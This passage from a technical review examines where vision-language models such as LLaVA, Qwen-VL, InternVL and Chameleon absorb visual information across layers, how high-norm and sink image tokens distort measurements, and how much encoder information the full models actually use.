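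In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy stayed stable at layers 1 to 4 whatever the question. After that it became sensitive to wording, and replacing the verb "show" with "feature" lowered it by about 40 per cent at layer 13. From around layer 14, accuracy recovered for rewordings that kept the answer "yes". It stayed low when the researchers asked about a plane, which changes the answer to "no". They name four stages:

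| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 32 layers | Qwen2-VL-7B, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Integration with the wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Reasoning | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Preparing the answer | from 16 | 21–28 |

The boundary between reasoning and preparing the answer comes from a variant that asks for "1" or "0" instead of "yes" or "no".

A third model, LLaVA-NeXT with LLaMA 3, went through nearly the same stages as LLaVA-1.5, although it receives about four times as many image tokens and was trained on different data. Yu and Lee conclude that these factors matter little and that the language model's architecture determines how many layers each stage takes.

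The first conclusion is reasonable for models with CLIP, which both LLaVA models use. The second goes too far, because Qwen2-VL has a different encoder from the LLaVA models, processes images at varying resolutions, and was trained differently, and any of these differences could have moved the stages. Its language model is also closer to LLaMA 3 than the explanation suggests, since both are decoder-only transformers with rotary position embeddings and grouped-query attention.

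In any case, the probes may not locate the layers where the language model takes in visual information. Answering "yes" requires recognizing that the picture shows an animal, but the classifier predicts the breed. Information about the breed may reach the last position at layers that don't affect the answer.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, offer more evidence on the number of image tokens. They compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has the same CLIP encoder but up to four times as many image tokens. At every layer they averaged the image states into one vector $X_V$ and the question states into another, $X_L$, and split the information these contain about the answer $Y$ into four parts:

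$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is information that both vectors contain, $U_V$ is available only from the image vector, $U_L$ only from the question vector, and $S$ only from the two together. In both models, $U_V$ usually peaked at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. $U_L$ rose steeply from about layer 19 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 18 in LLaVA-1.6, and made up about 80 per cent of the total by the final layer. Wu and colleagues interpret the decline in $U_V$ and the rise in $U_L$ as a conversion of visual information into language. The $U_V$ and $U_L$ curves each correlated above 0.96 between the two models.

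The estimates can't be the quantities in the formula. One of the six groups contains only yes-or-no questions, whose answers carry at most 1 bit of information, yet the four parts add up to 13.6 bits for that group. The way the estimates rise and fall over the layers may still be informative.

The study's knockout experiment also counts against the interpretation. When the researchers blocked the route from image to question at all 32 layers, the question states could no longer contain anything from the image, except what might leak through formatting tokens between the two. $U_L$ should have collapsed if it were mostly converted visual information, but it rose by 9.5 per cent for open questions about attributes. The steep rise near layer 19 is therefore poor evidence of where absorption happens. The comparison does suggest that adding image tokens does not change the layer-by-layer pattern,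 but the two models also started from the same version of Vicuna.

### Removing the image tokens partway through

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, deleted all image tokens after a chosen layer and ran the remaining layers on the text positions alone. For the text positions, this is equivalent to blocking all attention to the image from that layer on. If the answer stays the same, the text positions must already contain the image information needed to produce it.

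When LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL were tested on the same images, multiple-choice answers tolerated much earlier removal than captions did in all three. The model makes a single decision for a one-token answer but can draw on the image again for every word of a caption. With early removal, a model got fewer final answers right when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Which layers absorb visual information therefore depends on the task, so it would be misleading to compare encoders using captions from one model and short answers from another.

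When the image tokens stayed for more layers, LLaVA recovered most of its original performance and InternVL recovered the least. The encoder could explain this difference, since LLaVA uses CLIP and InternVL uses InternViT, but the language models and training also differ. Comparing InternVL3-8B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be a narrower test, because both started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. If they need the image tokens for different numbers of layers, the original language model can't be the only cause. Other possible causes include the encoder, the connector and the later training.

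Captions approached their full quality only when the image tokens stayed until late in the network, whereas InternVL2-76B needed them only for the first half. Different measures may again explain part of this difference. Ghosh and colleagues compared the meaning of whole captions, which also changes when a colour or position is wrong, while Kaduri and colleagues counted only objects.

Two other experiments in the paper help separate the language model's contribution from changes in the image tokens across layers. In one, the researchers replaced the image tokens at a given layer with their states from an earlier layer and left the text tokens as they were. The outputs kept almost the same meaning, even when the two layers were far apart. Doing the same to text tokens damaged the output, and the damage grew with the distance between the layers. So the image tokens apparently don't need to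 reach a certain stage before the text positions can take in their information. The timing must depend mainly on which layers contain heads that attend to this information, at least in the models tested.

In the other experiment, they removed the image tokens early in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL and fine-tuned these models to imitate the originals. Caption quality recovered almost completely at most of the removal depths, but answers about charts recovered much less. A model can therefore learn to take in visual information earlier without changing its encoder. If developers retrain the language model after swapping the encoder, the retraining alone could change which layers take in visual information.

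### Visual features that enter at several layers

In all the models so far, visual information enters the language model only at its input. Qwen3-VL works differently. It uses a design called DeepStack, which also adds features from intermediate layers of the encoder to the image positions inside the language model:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + F_\ell\big(v_i^{(m_\ell)}\big)$$

Here $v_i^{(m_\ell)}$ is the state of patch $i$ at encoder layer $m_\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is a separate connector for that layer. Qwen3-VL does this at the first three layers of the language model. Anyone who swaps the encoder in such a model has to choose several new encoder layers and train several connectors, so the swap changes the visual information entering the language model at more than one depth.

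Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, measured in which layers the attention of such models best picks out the relevant part of an image. They used 100 images in which annotators had boxed the evidence for the answer, and checked at each layer how well the attention weights separated image tokens inside the box from those outside. This score is 0.5 for random attention weights and 1 for perfect separation. In Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, it peaked at about 0.75 to 0.77 in layers 0 to 5. In GLM-4.6V-Flash, whose visual features enter only at the input, it peaked in layers 15 to 20 of 40.

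Raghu and Pandev note that these positions are consistent with where visual features enter each model. This explanation is plausible for Qwen3-VL, whose early peak coincides with the layers where the features are injected. It fits GLM less well, because GLM's visual features enter before the first layer and its peak comes much later. The models also differ in encoder, language model and training. Qwen2-VL has no such injection, yet in the probes its visual grounding appeared even earlier than LLaVA's, so early grounding might be typical of Qwen models for another reason. Switching off the injected features in Qwen3-VL and measuring again would give a first indication of whether injection causes the early peak. Training the same language model with and without injection would be a better test.

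The study measured only attention weights and ran no blocking experiments, as the paper acknowledges, so even a clear difference between the models would not show where they take in visual information. Attention to the marked evidence also fell by more than half between the first word of the model's reasoning and the end of its answer, on all three benchmarks and in all three models. A measurement at the final word could therefore miss information that the model took in much earlier.

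### Image content that passes through one token

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest difference between models. It compares two "native" multimodal models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four models built on pretrained language models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. Developers trained the native models on images and text from the start, without a pretrained language model or an encoder like CLIP. These models convert an image into discrete codes and can generate images as well as text.

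In every model, a special end-of-image token separates the image from the text that follows. This token received 40 to 50 per cent of the text's attention to the image at layers 2 to 6 in Chameleon-7B, and more than 30 to 40 per cent after layer 10 in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision, it received 10 to 20 per cent up to layer 13 and less than 10 per cent after that.

To find out which tokens contain visual information, the researchers took 10,000 photographs of animals and looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of each photograph's state at a given position. The measure is the share of neighbours that show the same kind of animal:

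$$\chi = \frac{1}{30\,n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,\mathcal{N}(i) \cap \mathcal{C}(i)\,\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of photographs, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of photograph $i$ and $\mathcal{C}(i)$ the photographs of the same class. With 100 classes, random neighbours would match about 1 per cent of the time. The end-of-image token exceeded 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and 0.25 in Emu3 after the first few layers. The ordinary image tokens in these models gradually lost the information beyond layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision they kept it throughout, at more than 0.4, while the end-of-image token started near 0.2 and fell below 0.1.

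Attention knockout confirmed that the native models, Chameleon and Emu3, pass visual information to the text through the end-of-image token. Blocking the text's attention to this token damaged their captions more than blocking its attention to all the image tokens did. The four other models showed no such dependence.

This shows that absorption can follow a different route, but we can't determine why from this comparison. Generating images doesn't seem to be enough to produce the gate, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images and don't have one. Unlike those two, Chameleon and Emu3 have neither a pretrained language model nor a text-aligned encoder, so either absence could be responsible. Testing a pretrained language model with DINOv2 would help separate the two explanations, since that combination lacks only the text-aligned encoder. Serra and colleagues found that fine-tuning a native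 model could spread the transfer over many image tokens, so the gate is not a permanent feature of the architecture.

The four models without a gate provide modest evidence about the effect of the encoder. Janus uses SigLIP, VILA-U converts CLIP-based features into codes, and Pixtral has its own encoder, yet all four models spread the transfer over many image tokens. This similarity doesn't show whether the transfer happens in the same layers.

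### Why the methods can name different layers

Knockout, probing and attention weights measure different things, so they can give conflicting results for the same model. Suppose that a head at layer 5 copies the sofa's colour to the question, and another head at layer 12 copies it again. A probe on the question's state finds the colour from layer 5 onward. Blocking either layer alone doesn't change the answer, because one copy is enough, so the colour is lost only when both layers are blocked.

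Attention weights can also mislead because a large weight transfers little if the vector it multiplies is short or contains nothing relevant. In Chameleon, for example, the last image token receives 66 to 86 per cent of the text's attention to the image in the middle and final layers, but its neighbours reveal almost nothing about what the picture shows.

In InternVL2-76B, attention and knockout give different results for which layers matter most when the model describes photographs, and attention alone would identify the wrong ones. The generated words attend most to the image at layers 0 to 5 and only moderately at layers 20 to 40. Yet the model describes photographs almost normally when it can access the image only at layers 20 to 40.

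Probing detects information that a linear classifier can extract, whether or not the model uses it, and can miss information encoded in other ways. Knockout detects only information that affects the output and that the remaining layers can't replace. Knockout is therefore the most direct of these methods for finding absorption layers, preferably with both tests that block a few layers and tests that leave only a few open.

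Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision on 4,800 pairs of true and slightly false descriptions of videos. They blocked attention from chosen parts of the text to the video at all layers at once, then used the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer favoured the true description. The resulting curve shows at which layers a preference becomes readable with that attention blocked, not at which layers the visual information normally arrives. The study does show that both models took in visual information mainly at the answer options, which contain the words to check against the video.

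### Comparing the same language model with different encoders

The table lists the models for which these studies report layers or a clear pattern. It gives each layer's position as a fraction of the language model's depth.

| Study | Model | Vision encoder | Language model | Layers, share of depth | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | CLIP | Vicuna 13B | 0–10%, then about 25% | knockout, nine layers at a time |
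| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | InternViT | Llama 3 70B | 25–50% | knockout, all other layers |
| Yu and Lee | LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | Vicuna 7B | grounding 3–13%, integration 16–34% | linear probes |
| Yu and Lee | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen's | Qwen2 7B | grounding 4%, integration 7–36% | linear probes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL | CLIP, Qwen's, InternViT | several | depends on the task, latest for captions | removal of image tokens |
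| Raghu and Pandev | Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B | based on SigLIP 2 | Qwen3 | 0–18% and 0–14% | attention weights |
| Raghu and Pandev | GLM-4.6V-Flash | a Vision Transformer | GLM | 38–50% | attention weights |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.6-7B | CLIP | Vicuna 7B | image peak 0–3%, language rise 56–59% | information estimates |
| Serra and colleagues | Chameleon-7B | none, discrete codes | trained from scratch | 6–19%, through one token | attention weights, knockout |
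| Testa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen's, SigLIP | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2 7B | not located | knockout, all layers |

No two rows differ only in the encoder. The two models in the last row come closest, with related language models and different encoders, but that study doesn't locate the layers. Knockout finds important layers between about 25 and 50 per cent of the depth in both LLaVA-1.5-13B, which uses CLIP, and InternVL2-76B, which uses InternViT. This suggests that a language model doesn't need CLIP to take in visual information in its lower middle layers. It doesn't show whether changing only the encoder would shift those layers.

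The nine frozen models that Krojer and colleagues built would allow a direct test. A researcher could block the flow of information from image to text a few layers at a time in each model, then compare the results for the three encoders attached to the same language model. A second training run of each connector would provide the baseline. Because these models learned only to write captions, the test would have to measure the probability of an object's name in a caption, using objects that all three models being compared mention.

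There is some reason to expect the language model to take in visual information at similar layers with different encoders, since the same frozen heads would read the tokens. Image tokens entering the language model also often resemble its middle-layer representations of text, so the heads in those layers may be best suited to reading them. If this explanation is right, an encoder whose tokens resemble text representations from a different layer should change where the visual information is taken in, even with the same language model.

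## Image tokens that say little about their own patch

An image token can describe its patch only if the encoder's vector for that patch does. Large vision transformers overwrite the local content of some vectors, such as those for plain stretches of sky or wall, with information about the whole image. The connector then passes these vectors to the language model with the rest. Encoders differ in how many such vectors they produce, so a difference that researchers measure inside the language model after swapping encoders may come from the encoder.

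### High-norm patches and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 2 per cent of DINOv2's patch vectors had a norm (length) roughly ten times that of the others. These vectors mostly came from uniform background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. Linear models predicted a patch's position and pixels less accurately from these vectors than from ordinary ones, but predicted what the whole image showed more accurately.

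The network probably overwrites the tokens of background patches because those patches are redundant. It can reconstruct their content from neighbouring patches, so it loses little, and attention lets other positions use what is stored there instead. CLIP's loss doesn't prevent this because it acts on one vector per image. The overwriting is more surprising in DINOv2, which also has a patch-level loss. But that loss covers only the patches hidden from the student network, and predicting a hidden patch of plain sky probably takes little information.

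Registers give the network somewhere else to store this information. They are a few learned vectors that Darcet and colleagues added to the encoder's input. These vectors take part in attention like patches and are discarded at the output. Encoders trained with registers no longer produced the high-norm patches. In 2025, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that retraining is unnecessary. They found a small set of neurons that produce the large values, and moved those neurons' activity to an extra blank position while the encoder was running.

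The effect appears in some versions of an encoder but not others. Darcet and colleagues found it in DINOv2 from the "Large" size upwards and in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, but not in the original DINO. Meta has published DINOv2 both with and without registers, so the name "DINOv2" alone isn't enough to tell which kind of patch vectors a language model received. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports high-norm patches in OpenAI's CLIP at 336 pixels, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. The evidence for SigLIP is less direct and comes from a measure of patch similarity instead of norms.

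### Whether they become sinks in the language model

A sink token draws much attention although it carries little information about its own patch or word. In language models, the start-of-sequence marker is often a sink. A high-norm patch doesn't automatically become one, because the language models used here divide every state by its root mean square before each attention step. Multiplying a vector by ten therefore doesn't change its attention scores.

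What distinguishes a sink is a very large value in a few particular channels. Fan and colleagues used a criterion from earlier work by Kang and colleagues:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}} > 20$$

Here $D$ is the width of the language model and $\mathcal{D}$ is a small set of channels (1415 and 2533 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2). In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens that meet this criterion do so only after layer 2, when a feed-forward step makes their states more like that of the opening marker. Fan and colleagues report that these tokens are different from the encoder's high-norm patches, which the language model makes little use of.

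Other researchers disagree. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues in which the encoder's high-norm patches become sinks in the language model. *NÜWA* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to discard image tokens to save computation, also found a link in LLaVA. It compared the three image tokens that had the largest norms with the three that had the highest attention weighted by its gradient, a measure of how much that attention affects the prediction. The two sets overlapped by 72 per cent for question answering and 66 per cent for locating objects. If LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens were ranked at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.5 per cent.

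The results may be compatible, because a token can affect the prediction without meeting the sink criterion. Fan and colleagues also selected patches by their norm at CLIP's last layer, using a threshold of 75, whereas LLaVA's connector takes its input from the layer before it. Applying both selection rules to the same images would show how many of the same tokens they select. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the overlap for SigLIP 2, so we can't tell from their figures whether the link remains when the encoder changes.

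### Removing sink and dead tokens

Fan and colleagues sorted LLaVA-1.5's image tokens into three groups as they left the connector. They clustered the tokens by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.9, and compared the clusters across 10,000 COCO photographs. About 30 per cent of the tokens, which they call dead, formed one large cluster that was nearly identical from one photograph to the next. When compared with the input embeddings, the dead tokens matched punctuation and word fragments, and they received less than 8 per cent of the text's attention to the image at every layer. Fan and colleagues call about 60 per cent of the tokens alive and the remaining 10 per cent or so sinks, a group in which they include the encoder's high-norm patches.

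To find out whether the groups matter, they removed each from the input of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The scores are averages over several benchmarks of each kind:

| Tokens removed | General | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Encoder's high-norm patches | 58.7 | 37.2 | 53.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| Language model's sinks | 58.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
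| Both kinds of sink | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many of the other tokens, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Removing the sinks made almost no difference. The attention they had received moved to sinks in the text before the image. Removing the dead tokens improved object localization by 3.7 points, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it by 5.5 points.

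This is good evidence that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need the sinks when it has all its other tokens. It doesn't show that high-norm patches contain nothing about the image. Fan and colleagues argue that they do contain nothing specific, because their average vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images. But suppose each such vector is the sum of a fixed part and a part that depends on the image, at right angles to the fixed part and unrelated between images. If the image-dependent part is $r$ times as long as the fixed one, the cosine between two images is

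$$\cos = \frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an $r$ of 0.10. In a vector of length 75, the image-dependent part could then have a length of about 7.5, so it could carry the image-level information that Darcet and colleagues detected.

Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that such tokens can be useful when few others remain. They kept an average of 128 image tokens per layer and found that taking norms into account when choosing them raised the MMBench score from 56.7 to 63.4 and GQA from 57.9 to 60.2. They measured the norm of each patch's key vector inside the encoder, which isn't what Fan and colleagues measured. Still, a summary of the image that is redundant among 576 tokens could easily be valuable among 128.

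How the software numbers the remaining tokens also complicates removal tests, because language models use these position numbers to locate things. One pruning method in Huang and colleagues' comparison renumbered the surviving tokens consecutively and scored 4.5 on RefCOCO with 128 tokens. Spreading the same tokens over the original range of positions raised the score to 21.4, with hardly any change on general questions. A drop in localisation after removing tokens may therefore be due more to lost position information than to lost content.

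### Dead tokens or padding

Padding could account for much of the dead cluster. LLaVA-1.5 pads photographs to a square, and many COCO photographs have a 4:3 aspect ratio. Such a photograph covers 18 of the 24 rows or columns of patches, so 144 of the 576 image tokens contain only padding. That is 25 per cent, close to the share of dead tokens. Padding has the same colour in every image, so its tokens should be nearly identical across photographs, and removing them should do little harm.

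The dead tokens' norms rose sharply only around layer 21 of CLIP's 24, where they also separated clearly from the other patches. This counts against padding as the whole explanation, because padding differs from a photograph from the start. Repeating the analysis on square photographs would show how much of the cluster is padding.

Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, and suggest that newer encoders supply richer, less redundant information. But these models also prepare images differently and merge neighbouring patches before the language model receives them, and their developers trained the encoder along with the rest of the model. Any of these differences could remove the clusters. The division into sink, dead and alive tokens therefore holds for LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP, whose 13-billion-parameter version shows nearly the same clusters,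 but not for image tokens in general.

The label "alive" is also generous for the remaining tokens. At the input, only about 2 per cent of the tokens inside an object's box resembled the embedding of the object's name, and the share levelled off at about 10 per cent after layer 7. The random removals show that the alive tokens matter as a group, but some may also be unnecessary.

### Patches that deviate from DINOv2

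Đukić and colleagues approached the problem through similarity instead of norms. In DINOv2, patches on the same cat have similar vectors. In CLIP, some of the cat's patches resemble patches scattered across the image more than they resemble the rest of the cat. To measure this, the researchers compared each patch's similarities to all $n$ patches in the two encoders:

$$\mathrm{SIC}(x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s(x_i, x_j) - s(x'_i, x'_j)\big)^2$$

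Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, $x_i$ is the patch's vector in CLIP or SigLIP, and $x'_i$ is DINOv2's vector at the same place. A high value marks a "semantically inconsistent" token.

Removing the most consistent tokens a few at a time hurt performance on CV-Bench more than removing the least consistent ones. This held in both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, and in all three sizes of Gemma 3, which uses SigLIP. The pattern therefore appears with two encoders, but the interventions aren't quite the same because each image token in Gemma 3 combines 16 patches. Most sink tokens had high inconsistency, but so did many other tokens.

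The measure uses DINOv2 as its reference, so it can't show whether any of DINOv2's own patches misrepresent their surroundings. The researchers used a version of DINOv2 with registers, which should have few high-norm patches.

They also trained LLaVA-1.5 with an extra loss that penalises inconsistency. The average inconsistency fell from 0.075 to 0.015, and the average score on five benchmarks that depend on spatial detail rose from 63.3 to 66.5. Training CLIP along with the language model in the ordinary way, without the new loss, produced most of that gain, raising the average score to 65.7 and reducing inconsistency to 0.052. A frozen CLIP and a CLIP trained this way thus supply noticeably different patch vectors, even though a comparison by name treats them as the same encoder.

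Huang and colleagues ran a similar test at every layer of CLIP and SigLIP 2. They took the patch at an object's centre, found the patches most similar to it, and measured how much these overlapped with the object. In CLIP, the overlap peaked in the middle layers. In SigLIP 2, this object-level detail appeared in later layers, and the trend was weaker. The best layer for the connector to read may therefore differ between the two encoders.

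### Vector length and similarity in the nine frozen models

Krojer and colleagues found the longest image tokens with DINOv2 in every language model they used, but the length also depended heavily on the language model. The longest vectors in OLMo had a norm of about 1,000, while some in LLaMA 3 and Qwen2 exceeded 100,000. The frozen encoders were the same for each language model, so the connector must have learned a different scale for each one, or the language model's layers must have lengthened the vectors. Both seem to happen, since the longest vectors occurred at the input in LLaMA 3 but at layer 24 in OLMo and Qwen2.

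Krojer and colleagues then examined the longest image token in each model. Its values followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution across all its dimensions (3,584 to 4,096, depending on the model), and no small group of dimensions dominated. The largest value in such a vector is typically only about four times the root mean square, far below the factor of 20 that marks a sink. So the longest image tokens in OLMo and Qwen2 are apparently not sinks of the kind Fan and colleagues describe. The comparison is less informative for LLaMA 3, because Krojer and colleagues measured its token at the input and sinks form later.

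DINOv2's large norms could come from its high-norm patches or from a larger scale for all patches. The maximum norm can't distinguish these explanations, but the median would, as would repeating the experiment with and without registers.

Fan and colleagues tested whether vector length matters by multiplying LLaVA-1.5's image tokens by 0.01 at the input. The early layers then changed the tokens' direction much more, roughly as they do with text, and the model understood images less well. They conclude that the connector makes the vectors long so that they pass through the early layers unchanged. The experiment supports the claim that length affects how much the direction changes, but it doesn't show that this is why the vectors are long. The rest of the model had trained with long vectors, so any drastic rescaling might have hurt it. Their retrained models are better evidence that image tokens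 can skip the early layers. When the tokens entered at layer 4, 5 or 6, average scores were 52.9 to 53.3, slightly above the original 52.7.

Similarity to text also differed between encoders. At layer 16, Krojer and colleagues measured each image token's cosine similarity to its closest match among words in context. For LLaMA 3 and Qwen2 with CLIP, the distribution had two peaks, at about 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. Qwen2 with DINOv2 showed a similar pattern, while the SigLIP models tended to have a single peak. The researchers suggest the lower peak may come from background patches and the higher one from the main content.

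For CLIP, the lower peak could also contain padding, because only the CLIP models received padded images. But padding can't explain the two peaks in Qwen2 with DINOv2, and it should also have produced two clear peaks in OLMo with CLIP, where they were less pronounced. High-norm patches alone are also an unlikely cause, because 2 per cent of tokens would hardly form a visible peak. Plotting similarity against norm, with the padding removed, would distinguish between these explanations.

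### How they can imitate a change of mechanism

Decodability is an average over all image tokens, so it depends on the mix. If a share $f$ of the tokens doesn't describe its own patch, the total is

$$D = (1-f)\,D_{\text{own}} + f\,D_{\text{other}}$$

where $D_{\text{own}}$ and $D_{\text{other}}$ are the decodabilities of the two groups. Suppose that a method finds fitting words for 70 per cent of ordinary tokens and 10 per cent of padding tokens. An encoder with no padding would score 70 per cent, and one with 25 per cent padding would score 55. The 15-point difference would look like an effect of language supervision, although the language model represents the photograph equally well in both cases.

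Krojer and colleagues' experiment can also overstate how well image tokens describe their own patches. Its judge accepts words for things elsewhere in the image, so a patch that holds a summary of the scene may pass. Replacing such patches with ordinary ones could leave decodability unchanged while making the image tokens much more useful for locating objects. High-norm patches may also explain CLIP's low score in Kravets and colleagues' test of location, if they respond strongly to objects anywhere in the image.

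Attention maps are even more sensitive to a few unusual tokens. Suppose five sinks receive half of a text position's attention to the image, the object receives 20 per cent and the background 30 per cent. With an encoder that produces no sinks, the same preference for the object over the background would give 40 and 60 per cent. The object's share would double even though the heads' preference for it hadn't changed. A measure based on rank, like the one Raghu and Pandev used for attention to marked evidence, is much less affected by sinks. With 500 image tokens outside the box, five sinks among them can lower its score by at most 0.01.

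Sinks could also affect knockout experiments, because blocking everything outside an object blocks most sinks too. Losing the sinks probably doesn't explain the large early effect that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-13B, since removing all of them from the 7-billion-parameter version didn't change its scores.

A researcher could use registers that need no retraining to move the high-norm activity out of CLIP's patches, then repeat the measurement with the same encoder weights, connector and language model. If decodability or the attention map changed about as much as it does after a swap to SigLIP, high-norm patches would be a plausible cause of the difference between the two encoders.

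## How much of the encoder's information the language model uses

Suppose a model built on DINOv2 can't identify which of two chairs is closer to the camera. DINOv2's vectors may contain too little information about depth, or the language model may receive that information and not use it. A better encoder would help only in the first case.

### Present, decodable and used

Let $Y$ be a fact about the picture, such as which chair is closer, and let $H$ be the image tokens. The fact is present in the tokens if knowing $H$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, meaning their mutual information $I(Y;H)$ is above zero. It is decodable if a chosen method recovers $Y$ from $H$ more often than guessing would. The model uses it if changing the part of $H$ that carries $Y$ changes the answer.

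Information can be present even though a given method fails to decode it. LLaVA-OneVision-7B receives a picture only as vectors from its connector. When the image comes first, every later image state depends on those vectors alone, so no layer can contain more about the picture than the input did:

$$I(Y;H^{(\ell)}) \le I(Y;H^{(0)})$$

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) matched points on one object to the corresponding points on another by looking for the most similar vector. The matches were correct 36.9 per cent of the time with the connector's output and 46.1 per cent of the time with vectors from inside the language model. The connector's output must already have contained the information behind the better result, in a form that the similarity search did not detect.

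Information can also be decodable from a model's internal vectors without affecting its answer. On questions about which of two pictures shares the style of a third, comparing vectors inside LLaVA-OneVision gave the right answer about 81 per cent of the time, while the model itself answered 54 per cent correctly, hardly better than guessing. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) describes a deliberate example, in which a small extra network computes a depth map from a model's image tokens and leaves the path to the text output unchanged.

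### Encoders alone and inside a model

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured how much encoders lose when a language model has to give the answer. They reused Karamcheti and colleagues' models with four different frozen encoders, so each model contains exactly the encoder that Fu and colleagues tested alone. (They describe the language models as frozen too, but Karamcheti and colleagues' recipe trains them.)

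In three of the six tasks, one image has a marked point and a second has four points labelled A to D. Depending on the task, the correct point marks the same part of a similar object (semantic correspondence), the same spot in different light or from another angle (low-level matching), or a part with the same function (object affordance). The direct readout, which bypasses the language model, picks the labelled point whose encoder patch vector is most similar to the marked point's. For art style, it compares texture statistics, and for 3D objects, it picks the odd one out among three or four pictures. For depth, it uses a small network trained to turn the encoder's vectors into a depth map, then compares the average depth in two boxes.

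The full models answered the same tasks as multiple-choice questions. Each cell gives the accuracy of the readout, then that of the full model, in per cent:

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 | ImageNet classifier | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 / 22.5 | 42.8 / 30.4 | 38.4 / 29.7 | 39.1 / 30.4 |
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 / 17.0 | 71.9 / 28.7 | 53.2 / 18.1 | 63.2 / 24.6 |
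| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 / 15.5 | 38.0 / 17.8 | 29.5 / 17.1 | 24.8 / 14.7 |
| Depth | 50 | 88.7 / 65.3 | 87.0 / 64.0 | 85.2 / 62.3 | 84.0 / 66.3 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 / 53.0 | 74.4 / 53.0 | 76.1 / 53.8 | 74.4 / 42.7 |
| 3D objects | 25–33 | 59.8 / 31.5 | 48.2 / 31.1 | 50.3 / 32.8 | 58.7 / 32.0 |
| Average loss, in points | | 31 | 23 | 20 | 22 |

The readout did better in all 24 comparisons. In Fu and colleagues' table, semantic correspondence lost 15 points and object affordance lost 17, both less than the average of 21.7 points for depth, which their text describes as the smallest loss.

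The full models gained little from the pictures. On depth they scored 62 to 66 per cent with the picture and 59 to 62 per cent with a blank image. On object affordance they scored below chance, and about the same with a blank image. The answer letters they chose also stayed much the same, so those choices seem to come largely from the language model's biases.

### Whether every encoder loses for the same reason

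DINOv2 lost the most, but all four models ended up near the level of guessing, so each loss is roughly how far the encoder's readout was above guessing. An encoder that does better alone therefore loses more, and DINOv2's larger loss doesn't show a problem specific to it.

DINOv2 had the best readout on five of six tasks, but the full model using it was best on none. Fu and colleagues conclude that benchmark rankings of full models may underrate DINOv2. That may be true, but the full models' scores are also too close to guessing to rank the encoders. Four of the tasks come from the BLINK benchmark, which has only 117 to 172 questions per task, according to the documentation for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope. A score of 30 per cent on 139 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. Even the gap between DINOv2 and SigLIP on semantic correspondence, 22.5 against 30.4, is only about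 one and a half standard errors.

The four models could also fail for different reasons. To answer "C", a model has to find the marked points and read the letters beside them. DINOv2 is a very poor encoder for reading text, so the model that uses it might match the points correctly and still not know which one is C. A CLIP model could read the letters but lack the detail needed to match the points. Marking the points with colours instead of letters would help show which explanation is right, though models are sensitive to the choice of marker. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) therefore provides BLINK's depth and semantic correspondence tasks with 16 kinds of marker, expanding 224 examples to 35,088.

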